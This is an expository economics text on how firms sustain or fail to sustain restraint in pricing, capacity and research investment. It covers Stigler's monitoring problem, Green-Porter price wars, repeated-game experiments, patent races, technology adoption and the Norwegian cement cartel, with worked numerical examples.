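Rivals may also never find out for certain that a firm has cheated. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats policing an agreement as a problem of information. Firms have agreed on a price, but each can secretly offer discounts. Rivals will probably find out about a firm that offers many. If they have a 1% chance of discovering each discount, they have a 63% chance of discovering at least one in a hundred, and will almost certainly discover at least one in a thousand. A firm that cheats will therefore concentrate its discounts on a few large buyers, so Stigler predicted that collusion would often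 hold against small buyers even where it failed against large ones.

When the discounts stay secret, the rivals have to infer them from the customers they lose, but some customers leave for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing a game with a die that may be unfair. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, since a fair die would produce a result at least that bad about one time in twelve. If the player instead loses 400 rounds out of 1,000, when a fair die would lead to about 300 losses, there is very good reason to leave the game.

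Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals would suspect it. In one of his examples, ten sellers serve a hundred buyers, and each buyer has a 90% chance of staying with its usual seller. A cheat can then take about 5% of an average firm's sales from each rival without arousing suspicion, or about 50% from all nine together. If the nine rivals pool their records, the limit falls to about 29%, but one of the firms supplying the records may be the cheat.

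Cheating is easier to spot when each seller has many customers, because luck averages out across them. Cheating is harder to spot when new buyers keep arriving, since they have no usual seller to abandon. Governments that open sealed bids in public reveal every firm's price, which makes cheating easy to spot. Stigler expected collusion to work best against buyers who report prices this honestly.

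Stigler also applied the argument to forms of competition other than price. Firms can see their rivals' advertising, product quality and customer service, so a promise to limit these may be easier to police than a promise about price. Patent licensing deals are harder to see. Firms may also not know what to agree on for research, because they may be unable to work out which directions would maximise their joint profit.

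Stigler admitted that his evidence was thin. In 1939 American steel buyers received larger average discounts on the products for which discounts varied most from buyer to buyer. Stigler took this as a sign that poor information encourages price-cutting. But when nearly everyone pays close to the list price, discounts can't vary much, so the average discount and the variation in discounts would tend to rise together anyway.

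### Price wars that nobody provoked

In Stigler's account, firms try to detect cheating. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself when uncertain demand hides what its members do. In their model, each firm chooses its output in secret, and all of them see the market price. A low price may mean someone has produced too much, or only that demand is weak. So whenever the price falls below a set trigger level, the firms return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume restraint.

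We can add this to the running example. Suppose neither firm can see whether the other has invested, but both see a published figure, such as the market price. Each year there is a 10% chance of a bad figure even if both have held back, and a 60% chance if one has invested. After a bad figure, both invest for T years and then hold back again. Let X be how much more this plan is worth to a firm today than permanent racing. A war of T years costs the firm a share 1 − δ^T of X, and there is a 10% chance that one begins next year, so

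X = 4 + δX − 0.1δ(1 − δ^T)X.

A firm gains 4 by cheating but raises the chance of a war by 50 percentage points. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the expected discounted loss from that added risk, 0.5δ(1 − δ^T)X, is at least 4.

With perfect observation and 10% interest, X is 44, as in the first calculation of what restraint is worth. If the firms respond to a bad figure by racing forever, X falls to 22, because bad luck will eventually end their restraint for good. A three-year war is slightly too short to deter cheating, but a four-year war is long enough and leaves X at about 33. These firms therefore do best with four-year wars, and they spend about two years in every seven racing even though neither ever cheats.

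Both firms know during the war that nobody cheated, because neither had a reason to. They still have to fight it, because if they agreed to overlook bad figures, each could invest every year and blame the market. An outsider who sees an industry alternate between restraint and bursts of heavy investment therefore can't conclude that the firms have failed to collude, since the bursts may be what makes the restraint possible.

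Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti later worked out how a cartel of this kind should choose its punishments. Pearce's explanation, quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), is that a milder punishment generally wastes more because the firms would have to use it in response to a wider range of signals, including many that honest firms also produce. The best plan therefore switches only between the best and worst equilibria.

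### What people do in the laboratory

Economists can't easily observe how patient a firm is or what it knows about its rivals, but they can control both in an experiment. In a typical design, two people play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a computer continues the game with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. When the game ends, each person starts a new one, usually with a different partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ.

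People responded more strongly to the prospect of future rounds once they had experience with the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. Managers can't replay their industry repeatedly with new rivals, so the smaller first-game effect may better predict how they would behave in an unfamiliar market.

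Whether δ exceeds the critical discount factor predicts cooperation reasonably well. By the seventh game, 14% of people cooperated in the opening round when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49% did when δ was high enough. So about half the players still defected at the start even where theory permits cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, one of the pooled papers, found that where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience.

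One reason is that the grim-trigger condition assumes that each player is sure of the other's strategy. Suppose A thinks there is a probability p that B follows the grim trigger, and that B will otherwise invest every year. If A starts by holding back, it gives up 4 in the first year compared with investing, whichever strategy B has. In return it has a chance p of saving 4 a year from then on. Holding back is the better choice if p × 4δ/(1 − δ) is at least 4, or

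p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is 0.5, A must be certain that B has chosen the cooperative strategy. When δ is 0.6, A must be 67% sure, and when δ is 0.91, only 10%. If A has no idea which strategy B has chosen, so that p is 50%, δ must be two thirds instead of one half. In the pooled data, when cooperation was an equilibrium but a player with a p of 50% would have done better to defect, people cooperated about as little as in one-shot games. They cooperated at high rates only when a small p was enough.

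The grim-trigger condition also leaves out what the victim of cheating loses, because under that plan nobody ever cheats. This loss can still affect whether people cooperate. In an experiment by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, some players faced the same δ and the same temptation to cheat as others, but they stood to lose eight times as much if they cooperated and their partner didn't, and they rarely cooperated. A firm that could go bankrupt after one betrayal might reasonably refuse to hold back even if δ were well above the minimum the condition requires.

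Some people defect even when conditions favour cooperation. Dreber, Rand and colleagues used payoffs equivalent to those of the running example with a δ of 0.75, at which cooperating is worthwhile if a player is at least 33% sure that its partner will cooperate too. An estimated 30% of the players defected throughout, and another 9% defected first and then copied their partner. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to start by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, which suggests that a truce will be harder to achieve in an industry where earlier ones were broken. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that patience, altruism, intelligence or training in economics makes people cooperate more in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium.

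Most players who cooperated also retaliated, either permanently or by tit-for-tat, which starts with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. Players became more tolerant when they couldn't observe each other's choices reliably. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber gave each choice a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite, and showed players only the resulting moves, not their partners' original choices. Strategies that retaliated only after repeated uncooperative moves, or that returned to cooperation after retaliating, accounted for 47% of behaviour when choices were always carried out as intended and 74% when they could flip.

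This tolerance may explain why moderate noise reduced cooperation less than one might expect. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared perfect observation with signals that were wrong 10% of the time. In the last four games, 65% of players cooperated in the opening round when observation was perfect. The figure was 73% when both players saw the same faulty signals and 61% when each saw only its own, the case closest to that of Stigler's firms. Heavier noise reduced cooperation more. In an experiment by Matsushima and Toyama, 78% of players cooperated at the start when private signals were right 90% of the time, but only 44% did when the signals were right 60% of the time. The 44% is about what Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect if the players had met only once.

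The pooled experiments matched people in pairs, so they can't show whether five firms would do as badly as the arithmetic suggests. Each round also had the same payoffs as the last, but a firm that cheats by building a factory still has the factory when the punishment begins.

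## Allowing for investments that last and races that end

In a repeated game, retaliation puts a firm that cheats back on equal terms with its rival. With real investments, retaliation rarely erases all of the lead the firm gained by moving first. If A cheats in the running example, its new sales force has a year to sign up customers before B's arrives, and some of those customers will stay with A.

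### What the cheat keeps

Let h be the extra yearly profit that A keeps because it moved first, so that it earns 6 + h during the punishment instead of 6. Cheating still gains A 4 in the first year, but after that it loses only 4 − h a year. Cheating does not pay if δ(4 − h)/(1 − δ) is at least 4, which we can rearrange as

δ ≥ 4/(8 − h).

| Lasting head start (h) | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
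|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 3.5 | 0.89 |
| 4 or more | none |

When h is 4, the cheating firm earns 10 a year during the punishment, the same as it would have earned by holding back. It keeps the 4 it gained in the first year and loses nothing later, so it will cheat however patient it is.

A head start this large is easier to get than it sounds. In the running example, the firms have to spend 4 every year. Suppose instead that 4 buys a plant that lasts forever, and that A builds one a year before B does. Once both have plants, the gains and losses between them cancel, neither has to spend any more, and each earns 10 a year. A has earned 14 once and will never earn less than 10, so h is 4 even though B has fully matched its plant. The punishment in the repeated game was wasting 4 a year, and firms that need to build only once can't threaten each other with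 that.

If a quarter of the plant wears out each year, A must spend 1 a year on repairs. It then earns 9 during the punishment, so h is 3, and the firms need a δ of at least 0.8. Wear and tear makes restraint easier here because it restores some of the yearly waste.

A head start also matters much less if it fades. Suppose A's extra profit is h in the first year of the punishment and then halves every year. With a δ of 0.9, h would have to be nearly 20 for cheating to be profitable, compared with about 3.6 if the extra profit were permanent. So an analyst needs to know both how big a lead is and how long it lasts.

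### Strategies that depend only on the state

Economists usually study lasting investments by looking for a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the current state and not on how the firms reached it. The state might be the two firms' capacities, for example. In any state, neither firm could gain by switching to another strategy, even one that depends on the whole history. Fudenberg and Koh prove for their model of AI developers that if a rival's strategy depends only on the state, the firm has a best reply that does too.

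In the running example, a firm that bases its decisions only on the state can't use the grim trigger. Nothing there changes from one year to the next, so the firm must do the same thing every year, and the only Markov-perfect equilibrium is for both firms to invest every year. If firms hold back in a Markov-perfect equilibrium, it must be because of how investing would change the state.

The economists Maskin and Tirole explain that a firm has reason to react to its rival's move when the rival is committed to that move for a while. If the rival can change course at any moment, it may have moved again by the time the firm responds, which makes the response useless. Installed capital with little scrap value provides that commitment.

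### Stopping early

In the first models of strategic investment, by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit, firms chose their capital only once. *Dynamic Models of Oligopoly*, in its chapter *Competition in Tangible Variables*, calls it "very restrictive" to assume that an established firm can't invest after a newcomer arrives. Spence later let two firms build up capital over time, and Fudenberg and Tirole (1983) studied that version in *Capital as a Commitment*. Nguyen (1987) describes both in *Capital Investment in a Duopoly as a Differential Game*.

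In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two firms start small, and each can add capital at any moment, up to some maximum speed. Capital never wears out, and a firm can't get rid of it. When one firm adds capital, it reduces the other's profit and incentive to invest further. Fudenberg and Tirole first considered firms that do not discount the future, so only the profits they end up with matter.

Suppose each unit of capacity earns a yearly profit, after all costs, of 12 minus the two firms' total capacity. If each firm expects to have no influence on the other and A has x units, B will want (12 − x)/2 units. At 4 units each, neither firm wants any more, and each earns 4 per unit, or 16 a year.

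In Spence's solution, both firms grow as fast as they can. If they start level, they stop at 4 units each. If A starts with a lead, it may go past 4, because its extra capacity leads B to stop sooner. A will build up to 6 units at most. If it does, B stops at 3 and each unit earns 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. B builds quickly to keep A from getting that far ahead.

Fudenberg and Tirole pointed out that the firms may also stop early. At 3 units each, each firm earns 3 × 6 = 18, which is more than the 16 it would get at the end of the build-up. A would still like to grow if B stayed at 3, since with 4.5 units it would earn about 20. But suppose each firm's strategy is to stop at 3 units and to build as fast as possible if either firm goes above 3. Then A stays at 3, because if it added anything, B would build too, and both would end up with 4 units, earning 16 each instead of 18.

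B would have liked to be bigger all along and held back only because its growth would have led A to grow too, so its response is not revenge. The firms have made no agreement, and neither has to remember who resumed investing first, because their capacities show that they have passed the stopping point.

This kind of restraint requires the firms to expect to stop at the same place, and there are many candidates, since any equal capacity between 2 and 4 gives each of them more than 16. The firms also need to be fairly close in size. Suppose A starts with 4 units and B with none. If both keep growing, A stops at 6, B stops at 3, and B earns 9. No earlier stopping point on their path would give B more than 8, so B has no reason to stop early. B knows that A will stop at 6 anyway and won't respond to anything B builds after that.

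Each firm must also notice quickly when the other builds. If A could secretly grow from 3 units to 6 while B stayed at 3, B would no longer want to build. A would then earn 18 from that point on, as much as under restraint, after earning more than 18 while it was building. A firm that discounts the future even slightly would prefer this. A monitoring lag therefore harms collusion more here than in the repeated game, because B may no longer have a reason to respond when it finds out.

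Fudenberg and Tirole extended the early-stopping result to firms that discount future profits. Nguyen worked out what such firms do when they don't stop early. The smaller firm builds as fast as possible until it reaches its final size, but the larger one may build, wait while its rival grows, and then build again. This is probably because capacity beyond what current demand justifies loses money at first and pays off only by limiting the rival's final size, so the larger firm delays buying it. A pause by the largest firm in an industry is therefore weak evidence of a truce.

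### Markets that grow and plants that wear out

Whether firms restrain themselves depends on how each expects the other to react to an expansion. In *Capacity Investment, Preemption and Commitment in an Infinite Horizon Model* (Reynolds, 1987), a firm invests less the more capacity its rival already has. Each firm therefore has a reason to expand now so that the other will expand less later, and both end up with more capacity than if they had fixed their plans at the start.

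In *Strategic Irreversible Investment*, Steg (2024) finds equilibria in which the reaction goes the other way. Demand rises and falls at random, and two firms can add any amount of capital at any time. If one firm invested more than planned, the other would also invest more, which deters both from doing so. The response is gradual, and neither firm switches to an extreme punishment. Firms can therefore wait for demand to rise before they build, instead of building early to keep the other out.

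Steg finds a range of such equilibria, from more to less aggressive. At the aggressive end, competition drives the net present value of any new investment to zero, as it would with a great many firms. The simplest strategies lead to this outcome, which Steg calls a "preemption trap". At the other end, strategies can be only so permissive, which limits how much profit they can sustain. An analyst can get some idea of which case applies from how the firms responded to each other's past expansions.

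In Spence's model, the leader's advantage comes from reaching a final point first. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, argues that this depends on the unrealistic assumptions that demand never changes and capital never wears out. If demand grows or plants need replacing, the firms never reach a final point, because there is always another opportunity to invest. The smaller firm then builds more than it otherwise would, to keep the larger one from taking the next opportunity. This makes overbuilding unprofitable for the larger firm. Fershtman and Muller (1984), in *Capital Accumulation Games of Infinite Duration*, likewise give conditions under which the firms' capital approaches the same levels whatever lead either had at the start.

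So growth and wear make it harder to shut a rival out, but they don't guarantee that the firms will hold back. Among the strategies Novy-Marx studies most closely, the best outcome for both firms is ordinary competition in which each takes the other's capacity as given, equivalent to 16 each in the example above. Novy-Marx also finds an equilibrium in which the firms share monopoly profits, but each must instantly match any departure by the other, which it can do only if it sees everything its rival does.

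### What patience can guarantee when the state changes

The folk theorem for repeated games assumes that the payoff table never changes. In 1995 Prajit Dutta proved a version for stochastic games, in which the state changes in response to the players' actions and to chance. His theorem requires that the starting state affect neither the set of long-run average payoffs the players can achieve nor the lowest long-run average to which the others can hold each player.

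Johannes Hörner, Takuo Sugaya, Satoru Takahashi and Nicolas Vieille proved a version of the folk theorem in 2011 for players who see only imperfect signs of each other's actions. The signs must be informative enough to reveal who has departed from the plan. The long-run payoffs available in equilibrium must also not depend on the starting state, which is true, for example, if the game keeps returning to every state whatever the players do.

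A permanent lead can break these conditions. Suppose moving first gives A a permanent head start worth 4 a year. While the firms are level, B can hold A to 6 a year by always investing, but once A is ahead, A can be sure of 10. How severely B can punish A therefore depends on whether A is ahead, and A can get ahead by cheating. If the head start instead halves every year, it makes no difference to A's long-run average, and B can still hold A to 6. Enough patience can therefore deter A from cheating to gain any head start that fades, but no amount of patience can deter it if the head start is permanent and worth 4.

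When the theorems' conditions fail, the firms may or may not be able to hold back. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, capital is completely irreversible, but the firms can stop investing early because each can respond before the other gets far ahead.

### Races for a prize

Once a patent race ends, the loser has no way left to retaliate. Economists first studied how much firms would spend on such races. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, each firm commits its whole research budget at the start, whereas in Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 version, each firm pays a yearly amount until someone wins. Each extra rival reduces a firm's spending in Loury's model once there are at least two firms, but increases it in Lee and Wilde's.

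Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the interest rate is 10%. A firm that spends 4 waits an average of five years for the discovery, and halving the wait costs four times as much. The firm pays once in Loury's version and every year in Lee and Wilde's. Each firm's equilibrium spending is as follows.

| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| Single payment at the start (Loury) | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| Yearly payment until someone wins (Lee and Wilde) | 12.9 a year | 20.0 a year |

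In Loury's version, more rivals reduce a firm's chance of winning but not the cost of its research, so it spends less. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm that wins gains the prize but gives up its place in the race. If the prize is worth 100, that place is worth about 28 with one rival, so winning gains the firm about 72. With four rivals, the place is worth only about 11, so winning gains the firm about 89, and it spends more to win sooner. An analyst predicting how a merger or a new entrant would affect a research race therefore needs to know how much of the cost the firms commit at the start.

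In both versions, firms would earn more if they all spent less. Two firms in Loury's version would maximize their combined profit by spending 4 each instead of 12.3, which would raise each one's expected profit from about 31 to 36. Buyers would then wait an average of two and a half years for the discovery instead of less than a year and a half. But each firm in Loury's version makes only one decision, so neither could punish the other for breaking an agreement to spend less. In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm could respond by spending more, but only until somebody wins.

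### Laggards who give up

A race may also end because one firm stops trying. In the 1980s, Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled races in which each firm watches the other's progress and adjusts its own effort. A small example shows how a firm that is behind can give up. Two firms take turns moving towards a finish, and the first to reach it wins a prize of 10. Taking one step in a turn costs 1, two steps cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16. Neither firm minds waiting.

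A and B both start four steps from the finish, and A moves first, taking one step. B could finish at once only by paying 16 for a prize of 10. If B takes fewer steps, A will finish on its next turn, because its last three steps would cost 9, which is less than the prize. So B gives up without spending anything. A no longer needs to hurry and takes its last three steps one at a time, spending 4 in total and making a profit of 6.

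B drops out because it can't win, and it gets nothing in return. To an outsider, this might still look like collusion, since one firm does no research and the other takes its time. When Harris and Vickers made progress uncertain, the laggard usually kept trying, but the leader worked harder, and both worked hardest when they were close.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues find conditions under which a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of the race. The outcome depends on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery.

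These results are discouraging for level firms that want to hold back together. If leapfrogging is impossible, the firm that breaks the truce may gain the whole prize with a single step, and its rival may give up instead of retaliating. But if laggards can easily leapfrog, a secret head start is worth less and the rival stays in the race.

### Adopting first or adopting together

Firms also race to adopt technology that anyone can buy. The cost usually falls over time, so they would gain by waiting, but each may fear that a rival will move first. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) explains why moving first is attractive. Once one firm has adopted, competition reduces what the second would gain, so adopting is not yet worth the cost for the second. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that two firms may still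 wait and adopt together if the gain from moving first is small enough.

Suppose each of two firms earns 10 a year without the technology and 12 a year once both have it. While only one has it, the other earns 8. The cost of adopting falls by 10% a year, and the interest rate is also 10%, so a firm saves about 20% of the cost by waiting a year. If the firms adopt together, each gains 2 a year, so the best time is when the cost has fallen to 10, when another year's delay would save only about 2. If one firm has already adopted, the other gains 4 a year by following, so it follows when the cost has fallen to 20.

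Whether either firm wants to adopt first depends on what it would earn as the only adopter. The table compares profits of 15 and 18 a year. The values are gains over earning 10 a year forever, measured at the moment the first mover would adopt.

| | Lone adopter earns 15 | Lone adopter earns 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the best time to move first | 25 | 40 |
| Value of moving first | 1 | 10 |
| Value of waiting to adopt together | 4 | 2.5 |

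A firm that could earn 15 does better to wait. If it adopts when the cost is 25, its rival will follow about two years later, and two years of higher profit don't make up for the higher cost. A firm that could earn 18 does better to adopt first, because it can do so early enough to have about seven years before its rival follows.

In the second case, each firm also wants to move before the other. If B plans to adopt when the cost is 40, A would rather adopt slightly earlier, and B would then want to adopt earlier still. This stops only when the first adopter would do no better than the second, which here happens at a cost of 80. Each firm is then 15 worse off than if the technology had never existed. Fudenberg and Tirole call this equality of payoffs rent equalisation, and show that it holds with two firms but not always with more.

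The first case also has an equilibrium in which the firms don't wait. If each expects the other to adopt first, one of them will adopt when the cost is 50, and both will be 12 worse off than without the technology. As in a stag hunt, a firm waits only if it trusts the other to wait. Still, when firms hold back in either of Fudenberg and Tirole's papers, they do so for the same reason. If one firm moves first, its rival will soon follow, because following is in the rival's interest.

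Late joint adoption can also be good for the public. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms that can invest several times in a growing market. If demand is very volatile, or if the market grows at close to the risk-free interest rate, then in the only equilibrium both firms adopt together at the date that is best for society. In that model, an early race would have wasted money on investment that didn't benefit buyers.

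### How large a prize restraint can survive

We can now add a finish to the running example. Suppose the firms are investing in research, and the first to succeed wins a prize that is worth W today and comes on top of its other profits. With a δ of 0.9, retaliation costs a cheat 4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36, and cheating gains 4 at once. That leaves 32 to deter the cheat from trying for the prize. If cheating raises its chance of winning by p, then restraint survives only if

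p × W ≤ 32.

A firm that held back for ever would have earnings worth 100 today. With a prize of 1,000, restraint fails if cheating adds more than 3.2 percentage points to the firm's chance of winning. If the prize were only 100, restraint could hold even if cheating added up to 32 points.

The limit of 3.2 points is slightly too high, because a firm that wins may also escape the punishment. If it escapes entirely, the limit falls to about 3.1. Slow detection lowers the limit much more. If rivals take four years to notice the cheating, the cheating firm gains about 14 before they respond and loses about 26 afterwards. Its net loss is then 12 instead of 32, so the limit falls to about 1.2 points. A four-year head start would probably also raise the firm's chance of winning by more than a one-year head start would.

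Patience helps less than one might expect, because a more patient firm also values a lasting prize more. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the value of a prize of 100 a year for ever rises from 1,000 to 2,000. The amount left to deter a cheat rises from 32 to 72, so the limit rises only from 3.2 to 3.6 points. However patient the firms are, the limit can never exceed 4 points, because a 4% chance of 100 a year is worth 4 a year, the same as the permanent head start that made retaliation useless.

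Restraint also becomes harder to sustain as the finish approaches. Suppose the race has a 20% chance each year of entering a final stage in which both firms race regardless of what happened before. Future restraint is then worth less, because it may soon end. The loss a cheat suffers from retaliation falls from 36 to about 10, which leaves only 6 to deter cheating, and the limit for a prize of 1,000 falls to about 0.6 points. If the firms knew exactly when the final stage would start, neither would hold back in the year before it, so neither would hold back in the year before that, and so on back to the start, as in a repeated game with a known last year.

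A firm probably can't estimate its chance of winning a research race to within one or two percentage points. Two firms that agree on everything except that chance may therefore disagree about whether their truce can last, and each may fear that the other thinks it can't.

The firms could also reduce the prize, for example by agreeing in advance that the winner will license its patent to the loser. If this cut the advantage of winning from 1,000 to 200, both firms would keep holding back unless cheating raised a firm's chance of winning by more than 16 percentage points. But a smaller prize gives each firm less reason to do the research, so buyers may have to wait longer for the discovery.

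## Choosing what to hold back on: prices, investment or both

The firms in the running example can hold back on only one thing. Real firms also set prices, and they may find those easier to agree on. *Semicollusion* (Steen and Sørgard, 2009), a survey of the subject, points out that firms can often see each other's prices and can answer a price cut almost at once. (Stigler's secret discounts are an exception.) A research budget is harder to see, and a new plant takes years to match. Many cartels have therefore fixed prices while their members kept competing in other ways. Economists call this partial collusion or semicollusion. An early use of the second term is in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets* (Fershtman and Muller, 1986).

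A price agreement can start an investment race that would not otherwise happen. In the running example, neither firm invests if investing costs 9 instead of 4, and each earns 10. Suppose they agree to raise prices, no customers leave the market, and the profit on each customer rises by half. If neither invested, each would earn 15. But the customers that a lone investor takes are now worth 12 instead of 8, and 12 is more than the cost of investing. Both firms therefore invest, and each earns 15 − 9 = 6. This is 4 a year less than each earned before the price agreement, and they can avoid the loss only by holding back on investment as well.

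### How fixing the price can lower profits

Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous semicollusion*, found the same effect in a model where buyers respond to the price. Two firms with identical products each build capacity first and then sell. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units at a price of p, each unit of capacity costs 10, and production itself costs nothing.

If the firms compete in both stages, neither builds capacity it won't use. When B has k units, A does best with (90 − k)/2, so they settle at 30 units each. The price is 100 − 60 = 40, and each firm earns 30 × (40 − 10) = 900.

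Now suppose the firms fix the price in the second stage. They have already paid for their capacity, so they choose a price of 50, which brings in the most revenue. They sell 50 units for 2,500 and divide the sales in proportion to capacity. When choosing capacity, each firm therefore faces the Tullock contest described earlier, with a prize of 2,500 and spending on capacity as the effort. Two firms in such a contest each spend a quarter of the prize, here 625, which buys 62.5 units of capacity. Together they build 125 units of capacity to sell 50 units, and each earns 1,250 − 625 = 625.

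| | Capacity per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete on both | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Collude on price only | 62.5 | 50 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Collude on both | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 |

The last column shows how much more buyers would have been willing to pay than they did pay. With both firms' profits added, the total is 3,600 under competition, about 3,040 under full collusion and 2,500 under the price agreement.

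Cheaper capacity helps competing firms but not firms that fix the price, which still spend 625 each and build more. The price agreement lowers profits whenever a unit of capacity costs less than 25. At 25 or more, even competing firms build so little that the price is at least 50, and the agreement changes nothing. So in this model two firms never gain by fixing the price alone, and neither do larger groups. For example, if a unit of capacity costs 10, five firms would earn 225 each if they competed and 100 each if they fixed the price.

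The firms fix the price anyway because, once they have built their plants, they earn more by colluding than by competing. As Steen and Sørgard note, a promise not to collude later isn't credible unless something binds the firms to it. A well-enforced ban on price fixing would therefore raise these firms' profits.

They would do even better to agree only on capacity. If each builds only 22.5 units, each can sell everything at 55 without agreeing on price, since neither has spare capacity to serve the other's customers. Some cartels work this way. CCLE, a competition research centre at Stellenbosch University, gives the examples of steel producers that close blast furnaces and airlines that agree not to add seats. But a firm that breaks a capacity agreement may gain a lasting head start.

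The result depends partly on dividing sales in proportion to capacity, a rule real cartels have often used. The German coal cartel of the 1920s set quotas as percentages of capacity, and capacity grew to about 25% above the industry's highest output in a boom. Other rules can have a similar effect. Osborne and Pitchik found that firms that bargain over their shares still build spare capacity, because it strengthens their threat to flood the market. In Davidson and Deneckere's model, firms use spare capacity to punish price-cutting, so some of the capacity that looks wasted keeps the price up.

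Fershtman and Gandal also modeled firms that invest in research to lower production costs, instead of in capacity. Firms that expect to collude in the product market again invest more than firms that expect to compete. But the research is useful, unlike an idle plant, and collusion lowers the firms' profits only if research is cheap enough for them to do a great deal of it.

### Norwegian cement

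Norway's cement producers ran a legal cartel with very similar rules. *On the Workings of a Cartel* (Röller and Steen, 2005) describes a joint sales office, founded in 1923, that came to sell the cement of all three producers. The office decided how much to sell in Norway and divided those sales by each firm's share of total capacity, but it set no limit on capacity. The firms exported the rest of their cement at the world price, which was below the full cost of making it.

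Suppose cement sells for 500 kroner a tonne in Norway and 250 abroad, and the firms sell 60% of their output at home. A firm with a third of the capacity adds enough to make one more tonne. Its home quota rises by 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 tonnes, and its rivals have to export that much more. The firm earns 250 from the extra tonne at the export price, plus 0.4 × (500 − 250) = 100 from selling more of its output at home, so it will expand even if the tonne costs 340 to make.

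Until the mid-1950s the firms needed government permission to expand. Between 1955 and 1968 their production rose 150%, while Norwegian consumption rose 50%. By 1968 they were exporting 828,000 tonnes a year, almost as much as their total production in 1955.

The firms probably didn't expand because they overestimated future demand. In 1957 one of them forecast that Norway would use 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and the actual figure was 1.358 million. Röller and Steen also doubt that the firms expanded to keep newcomers out, since producers elsewhere in Europe had the same reason to do so but expanded much later.

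Steen and Sørgard (1999), in *Semicollusion in the Norwegian cement market*, tested the explanation in another way. If the firms had also colluded on capacity, growth in home demand would have drawn cement away from exports. If they were competing for quotas, a larger home market would have led them to build more capacity, and exports would have risen too. They found that exports rose with home demand in 1956–1967 but not before the Second World War, when the home market was much smaller.

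Röller and Steen estimated how profits and buyers' gains would have changed if the firms had competed or merged instead. The figures are in millions of kroner at 1985 prices.

| Alternative to the cartel | Firms | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 1955–1968 | −669 | +1,468 | +799 |
| Monopoly, 1955–1968 | +189 | −285 | −96 |
| Competition, 1968 alone | −107 | +237 | +131 |
| Monopoly, 1968 alone | +48 | −37 | +11 |

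Unlike the firms in Fershtman and Gandal's model, the cement producers still earned more than they would have by competing. They kept about 78% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought them over the whole period, and about 69% in 1968. One likely reason is that they recovered part of the cost of their surplus capacity through exports.

Röller and Steen conclude that the quota rule benefited consumers rather than firms, but this is true only in comparison with a monopoly, and buyers would have gained far more from competition. The sales office compared selling a tonne at home with exporting it at a low price, so it sold more in Norway than a monopolist would have, and at a lower price.

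These estimates depend on the firms' costs, which were calculated by already assuming that the firms expanded to win quotas. The calculated costs move closely with the firms' accounting figures (a correlation of 0.96, or 0.59 for year-to-year changes), which makes the assumption more plausible.

The firms might have kept more of the profit if they had limited capacity too. In a study of Japanese export cartels summarised by Steen and Sørgard, only four of twelve cartelised industries performed well, and three of those four had restricted capacity as well as price.

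### Cooperating on research while competing on output

Firms can also cooperate on investment while competing for customers. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled this in 1988 for research that reduces costs. The outcome depends on spillovers, meaning how much one firm's research helps its rival.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost starts at 40. A firm that does x units of research pays 2x². The research lowers its own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx, where β is between 0 (no spillover) and 1 (the rival benefits equally). The firms choose their research first, then their output.

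If A's unit cost is a and B's is b, competition in the second stage leads B to produce (100 − 2b + a)/3. B's output therefore rises by 2/3 when its own cost falls by 1, and falls by 1/3 when A's cost falls by 1. One more unit of research by A lowers A's cost by 1 and B's by β, so it changes B's output by

(2β − 1)/3.

B's profit from sales rises and falls with its output, so A's research hurts B if β is below one half and helps B if β is above it.

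A firm that chooses its research alone ignores this effect, but firms that choose together take it into account. When β is below one half, they do less research than they would separately, because each firm's research partly takes business from the other. When β is above one half, they do more, because each firm counts the benefit to its rival. With no spillover, cooperation cuts each firm's research from 7.5 to 3.5 and raises the price from 55 to 57.6. With full spillover, it raises research from 3.8 to 8.6 and lowers the price from 55 to 48.6. So buyers are worse off when firms cooperate to escape a research race.

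In this model, the firms never lose by cooperating, because they can always agree on the amounts they would have chosen separately. In the capacity model, by contrast, the price agreement came last, so the firms competed beforehand for a larger share of the profit it would bring.

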